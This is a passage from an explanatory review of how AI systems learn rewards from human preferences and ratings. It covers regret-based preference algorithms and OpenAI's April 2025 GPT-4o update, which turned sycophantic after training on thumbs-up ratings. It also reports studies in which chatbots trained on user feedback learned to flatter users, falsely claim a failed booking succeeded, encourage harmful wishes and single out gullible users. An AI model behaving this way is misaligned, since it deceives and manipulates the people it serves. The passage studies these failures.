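A very similar mistake did no harm in Knox and colleagues' analysis. The difference is that an advantage, unlike a reward attached to a state, subtracts the value of the state the agent was already in, so the agent earns nothing for staying in a promising one. If people only compare two moves from the same state, their choices fit the advantage and the state reward equally well, because the starting value is the same for both moves. What the reward model learns then depends on how its designers built it.

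In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy had earlier suggested that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward in the clip plus the reward they expect to follow from its final state. If people actually judge by partial return, an algorithm based on this assumption still recovers the right reward, because it can set the expected future reward to zero. An algorithm that assumes people judge by advantage may instead learn a reward that conflicts with what they want. The regret model is therefore a riskier assumption than its success in the van game might suggest.

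### Tests on robots and language models

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) removes the computationally intensive search for the best behaviour under each candidate reward. It replaces each action's advantage with the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives that action, and fits the policy directly to people's choices. Because this method has no reward model, the agent has no learned reward to collect by going in circles.

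Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, criticize this approach for scoring each step as if the best policy would take over afterwards. If a robot arm reaches for a cup correctly but usually drops it, the reach counts as perfect, although a viewer who knows the robot may expect a broken cup. Their method instead measures how far the policy that produced the clip would fall short of the best one. In simulated robot tasks, this improved learning from stored clips, including clips from a mixture of policies. The method works best when someone has recorded which policy produced each clip.

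Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that people may not know the best policy. They assume that a viewer adds up the reward in a clip and estimates, possibly with some error, how the agent in it would continue. For example, someone who does not know the shortest route can still see that one agent is getting nearer to the goal. The paper's algorithm outperformed three others in most tests on simulated robots and a language model, and its lead was larger on longer tasks.

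Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test on language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. Their method, RePO, scores a step by how the model that wrote it would probably continue. They compared it with DPO, which trains a model directly to favour the preferred reply, and KTO, which draws on research into how people weigh gains and losses. The table gives results for two sizes of model on Arena-Hard, a chat test judged by another language model, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

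| | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard wins, 1.7 billion parameters | 23.4% | 30.4% | 27.1% |
| Arena-Hard wins, 4 billion parameters | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| MATH, 1.7 billion parameters | 53.4% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| MATH, 4 billion parameters | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% |

RePO beat DPO in all four rows, but KTO beat RePO in three of them. On AlpacaEval 2, another chat test, RePO had the highest win rate with both models.

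Kim and colleagues also cut the endings off correct solutions and trained the models to prefer the complete versions. With the smaller model, this raised DPO's score on school mathematics problems from 73% to 78%, while RePO stayed at about 80%. They conclude that RePO already builds in what DPO has to learn from examples. But elsewhere in the paper they put DPO at 77% without the extra examples, which would make the gain only about one point.

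No person made the comparisons in these experiments. Language models generated the data for the chat tests, and each mathematics pair matched a correct solution with an incorrect one. The results show that a regret formula can train a model well, but they do not show whether people judge by regret. Such limited testing is common. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of research from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms for learning from preferences had been tested on people other than their authors.

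### The case for partial return

Researchers who keep the partial-return model rarely claim that it describes people accurately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, presents the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation of a complicated process, useful because it gives a simple quantity to minimise. Assmus and colleagues replace the formula but say that it has worked well in practice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that it makes rewards easier to learn and that much research already builds on it.

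This defence is strong for single replies, where the two models lead to the same training procedure. The van game also gives it some support, since both models led to good driving once there were enough choices. The defence is weaker for agents that take many steps and have to decide when to stop, because the unknown constant can determine whether they finish.

For some systems, the larger problem may be that the reward model scores each clip separately. *Robometer* (2026) describes a reward model for robots that can take two videos together and predict which one better follows an instruction. Training it to compare videos this way, instead of on separate Bradley–Terry scores, raised a measure of how well it ranked videos from 0.33 to 0.66, without replacing partial return with regret.

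### Ratings as ranks

Instead of comparing clips, people can rate them one at a time. Ratings can show that two clips are both bad, which a choice between them cannot. But people use rating scales differently. In the January 2026 study described in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, the eight participants chose how many grades to use. Some used 4 and others as many as 12, so a grade of 4 could be the highest mark from one person and a poor one from another. Some participants also gave a particular grade to only one clip.

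To solve this, the researchers used only the order of the grades. Their algorithm picks one clip from each grade a person has used, adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, and ranks the clips by these sums. It then adjusts the reward model to bring this ranking closer to the person's own. Agents trained this way on the participants' ratings learned faster and performed better than agents trained with an earlier method that needs fixed boundaries between grades.

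The algorithm still assumes that a higher grade means a larger sum of rewards. If a participant gave a clip a high grade because the robot had reached a good position, the reward model would assign the steps in the clip rewards that the participant expected later. When the clips are equally long, the order of the grades also doesn't determine the zero point of the rewards, so in a task that can end early, the agent may still learn to delay finishing.

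## ChatGPT in April 2025: users' thumbs-up ratings as a training reward

Developers often pay people to compare a chatbot's replies, but users can also rate them by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks when training an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. This could be a very large-scale case of the mismatch between message and reward, though some users may have liked the flattery and meant the approval they gave.

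### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave more detail.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

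During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's replies using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but it called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed. In its first account, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of training, so it is unclear how much of the signal was new.

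A small change in weights can change which reply earns the higher reward. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the honest reply leads by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.04. If they make up 30%, the flattering reply leads by 0.04. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

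Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use with those of other users. The users seemed to like the new model. But training had used thumbs ratings as a reward, so the same ratings were unlikely to reveal that this had been a mistake. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

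According to The Decoder's summary of *New York Times* reporting, a version labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had reportedly warned that it was too sycophantic. If so, return visits helped get the update released, whatever part thumbs ratings played in training it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even if A/B tests look good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback, but it did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

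### What a thumb can mean

A user who asks ChatGPT to check a business plan may give the reply a thumbs-up because it was correct, pleasant to read or quick, or because it agreed with them. A reward model learns which features of replies tend to go with a thumbs-up. Training then increases those features, and it can add praise much more easily than accuracy.

The virtual dogs went in circles to collect more praise, which a chatbot trained on single replies cannot do. But short-sighted learning worked in Knox and Stone's maze partly because the trainer knew where a turn led before praising it. A user who gives a thumbs-up to advice about leaving a job does not yet know how the advice will turn out.

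Even accurate ratings can teach a model to agree too much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of people's choices between chatbot replies. When a user had made a valid factual claim, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by about 14 percentage points in two of the collections. Agreeing with a valid claim is right, but a reward model may misread approval of a correct reply as approval of agreement in general, and then reward agreement with false claims too.

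Training can also exaggerate a slight preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of RLHF that multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The reward is r, and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting the user. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people then prefer the agreeing reply 62% of the time and the correction 38% of the time. After training, the model agrees 41% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 4 and 98% at β = 10.

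Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. On roughly 30–40% of these questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the user. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Optimising a reward can therefore increase or reduce flattery, depending on which replies the reward favours.

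### Simulated users who give thumbs

Five months before the ChatGPT update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reported the effects of training a chatbot on such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. They trained the chatbot with KTO, which can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply and does not need pairs of replies to compare. They then collected new conversations with the retrained model and repeated the process. The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns.

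| Situation | What earned a thumbs-up | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a therapist | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
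| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and, in the therapy conversations, even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. At first the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible, but the result did not depend on this.

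The remedies only partly worked. In the therapy conversations, the model remained harmful even when up to 75% of the training data came from ordinary safety datasets. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model often helped, but in the booking task it led the chatbot to discourage users from travelling instead of lying to them. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often did not change, and when 2% of users rewarded harm, the therapy model scored the same as before training. A sycophancy test like the one OpenAI lacked might therefore have missed behaviour aimed at a few users, though the GPT-4o update was sycophantic enough for the public to notice.

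The experiment involved no real people. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected problems, and they call the third unrealistic. The experiment shows that training on thumbs-up ratings can produce manipulation, but not how often this would happen in a real product.

The booking and therapy conversations also fail for different reasons. A user who approves of a false booking confirmation wants a ticket and believes they have one. A learner that took the approval as evidence that the user wants a ticket would have no reason to lie. In the therapy conversations, the simulated user wants encouragement and gets it, so a learner that correctly worked out what this user wanted could still give the harmful reply.

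### Real users' hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did a similar experiment at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, but they do so for only about one reply in 1,000, far less often than Cobot's users rated its actions. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then gave randomly chosen users versions of the chatbot trained with different weights on the heart reward. Each version received at least a million prompts.

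| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in hearts | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is fewer than three extra hearts per 10,000 replies. Han and colleagues report an accompanying 16% fall in helpfulness, but that percentage means little because the helpfulness score comes from comparisons and has an arbitrary zero point. On the usual Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 means raters would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time.

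Excessive goodbyes are the clearest example of a chatbot misreading its users' ratings. People often gave a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, even to users who had not finished their conversations. In one conversation, it repeatedly said goodbye to somebody typing gibberish.

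But the number of hearts also rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where many people may have wanted the warmer tone. The heart model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy itself.

### Sycophancy from other sources

Sycophancy may have causes other than ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Developers usually train a model to imitate example replies before training it on preferences. After the imitation stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

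In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models and found that when sycophancy appears in training depends on what counts as sycophancy. Models trained only to predict text already tended to defer to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". They largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, but every version with further training gave up correct answers more often after such objections.

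Neither study included training on a product's thumbs ratings, and none of the models had more than about 8 billion parameters. The studies also don't address why GPT-4o became noticeably more sycophantic from one version to the next, which a tendency already present in both versions cannot explain. The changes to memory might explain part of the increase. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inserting a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

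### Learning from what users write next

A user's next message often reveals what a thumb leaves out. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use it as evidence about how the model should have replied. They show the model the original conversation together with the user's next message, and calculate how this changes the probability of each token in the reply it gave. The score for a token is

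ln(probability with the next message / probability without it)

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes or no answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. If the complaint reduces the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.05, the comma gets a score of about −2.5. The complaint need not penalize the word "YES", whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply.

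The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 real conversations selected because they contained feedback. Its win rate on the chat test, AlpacaEval 2, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains and slightly reduced performance on hard mathematics and coding questions. When the next message changed the subject, the feedback scores were close to zero, so the change counted as neither praise nor blame.

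This is much closer to the communicative reading, but it may not prevent sycophancy. If a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, the method works out how the same model would have replied if its input had included the objection. Yao and colleagues found that trained models often give in to objections, so the method could turn a single concession into a lasting habit. The main tests did not measure this. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users could steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, because the method cannot distinguish good influences from bad ones.

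*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that improved personalisation and instruction-following. One uses follow-up messages to rewrite unsatisfactory replies, and the other uses a reward model that takes a user's long-term history into account. That history could help a model interpret ambiguous approval, but it could also encourage the model to agree with the user, as the user profiles did.

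### Whether users meant their approval

Shapira and colleagues suggest that people may be especially likely to reward agreement when they rate replies to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do with thumbs ratings. Their reason is that a rater who shares the false belief in a question will tend to prefer a reply that confirms it.

Data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the idea some support. When users made invalid moral claims, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own prompts. It trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection that accounts for differences in values across five countries. But the collections also differed in topics and models. Across all claims, the more agreeable reply led by 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and by 10.6 in a collection rated by crowdworkers.

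A user who gives a false reply a thumbs-up may want the truth and believe the reply is true. Training the model to repeat the falsehood would then be a misreading of what the user wants. If the user would give the same thumbs-up after learning that the reply was false, the rating was not misread, and the fault lies in what the user likes or in the decision to train on it. Further evidence could show which explanation fits GPT-4o better.

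| Evidence | What it would show | Public for GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|
| New ratings from the same users after they learn of errors or see the results of advice | Whether they still approve when better informed | No |
| Ratings separated by whether the user's claim was true | Whether the model extended approval of justified agreement to false claims | No |
| Users' reasons for their ratings | Whether they were judging accuracy, tone or something else | No |
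| The same update trained without the thumbs signal | Whether thumbs caused the change at all | No |

The closest public evidence is about Anthropic's Claude rather than ChatGPT. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or leave Claude to make the user's value judgements or personal decisions. The flagged conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

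Approval was also above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, but it was well below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or used its words as their own. Users often expressed regret in these lower-rated conversations. This suggests that some people approve only until they notice the harm. But the ratings came from different people and covered whole conversations, so they do not show anyone changing their mind about the same reply.
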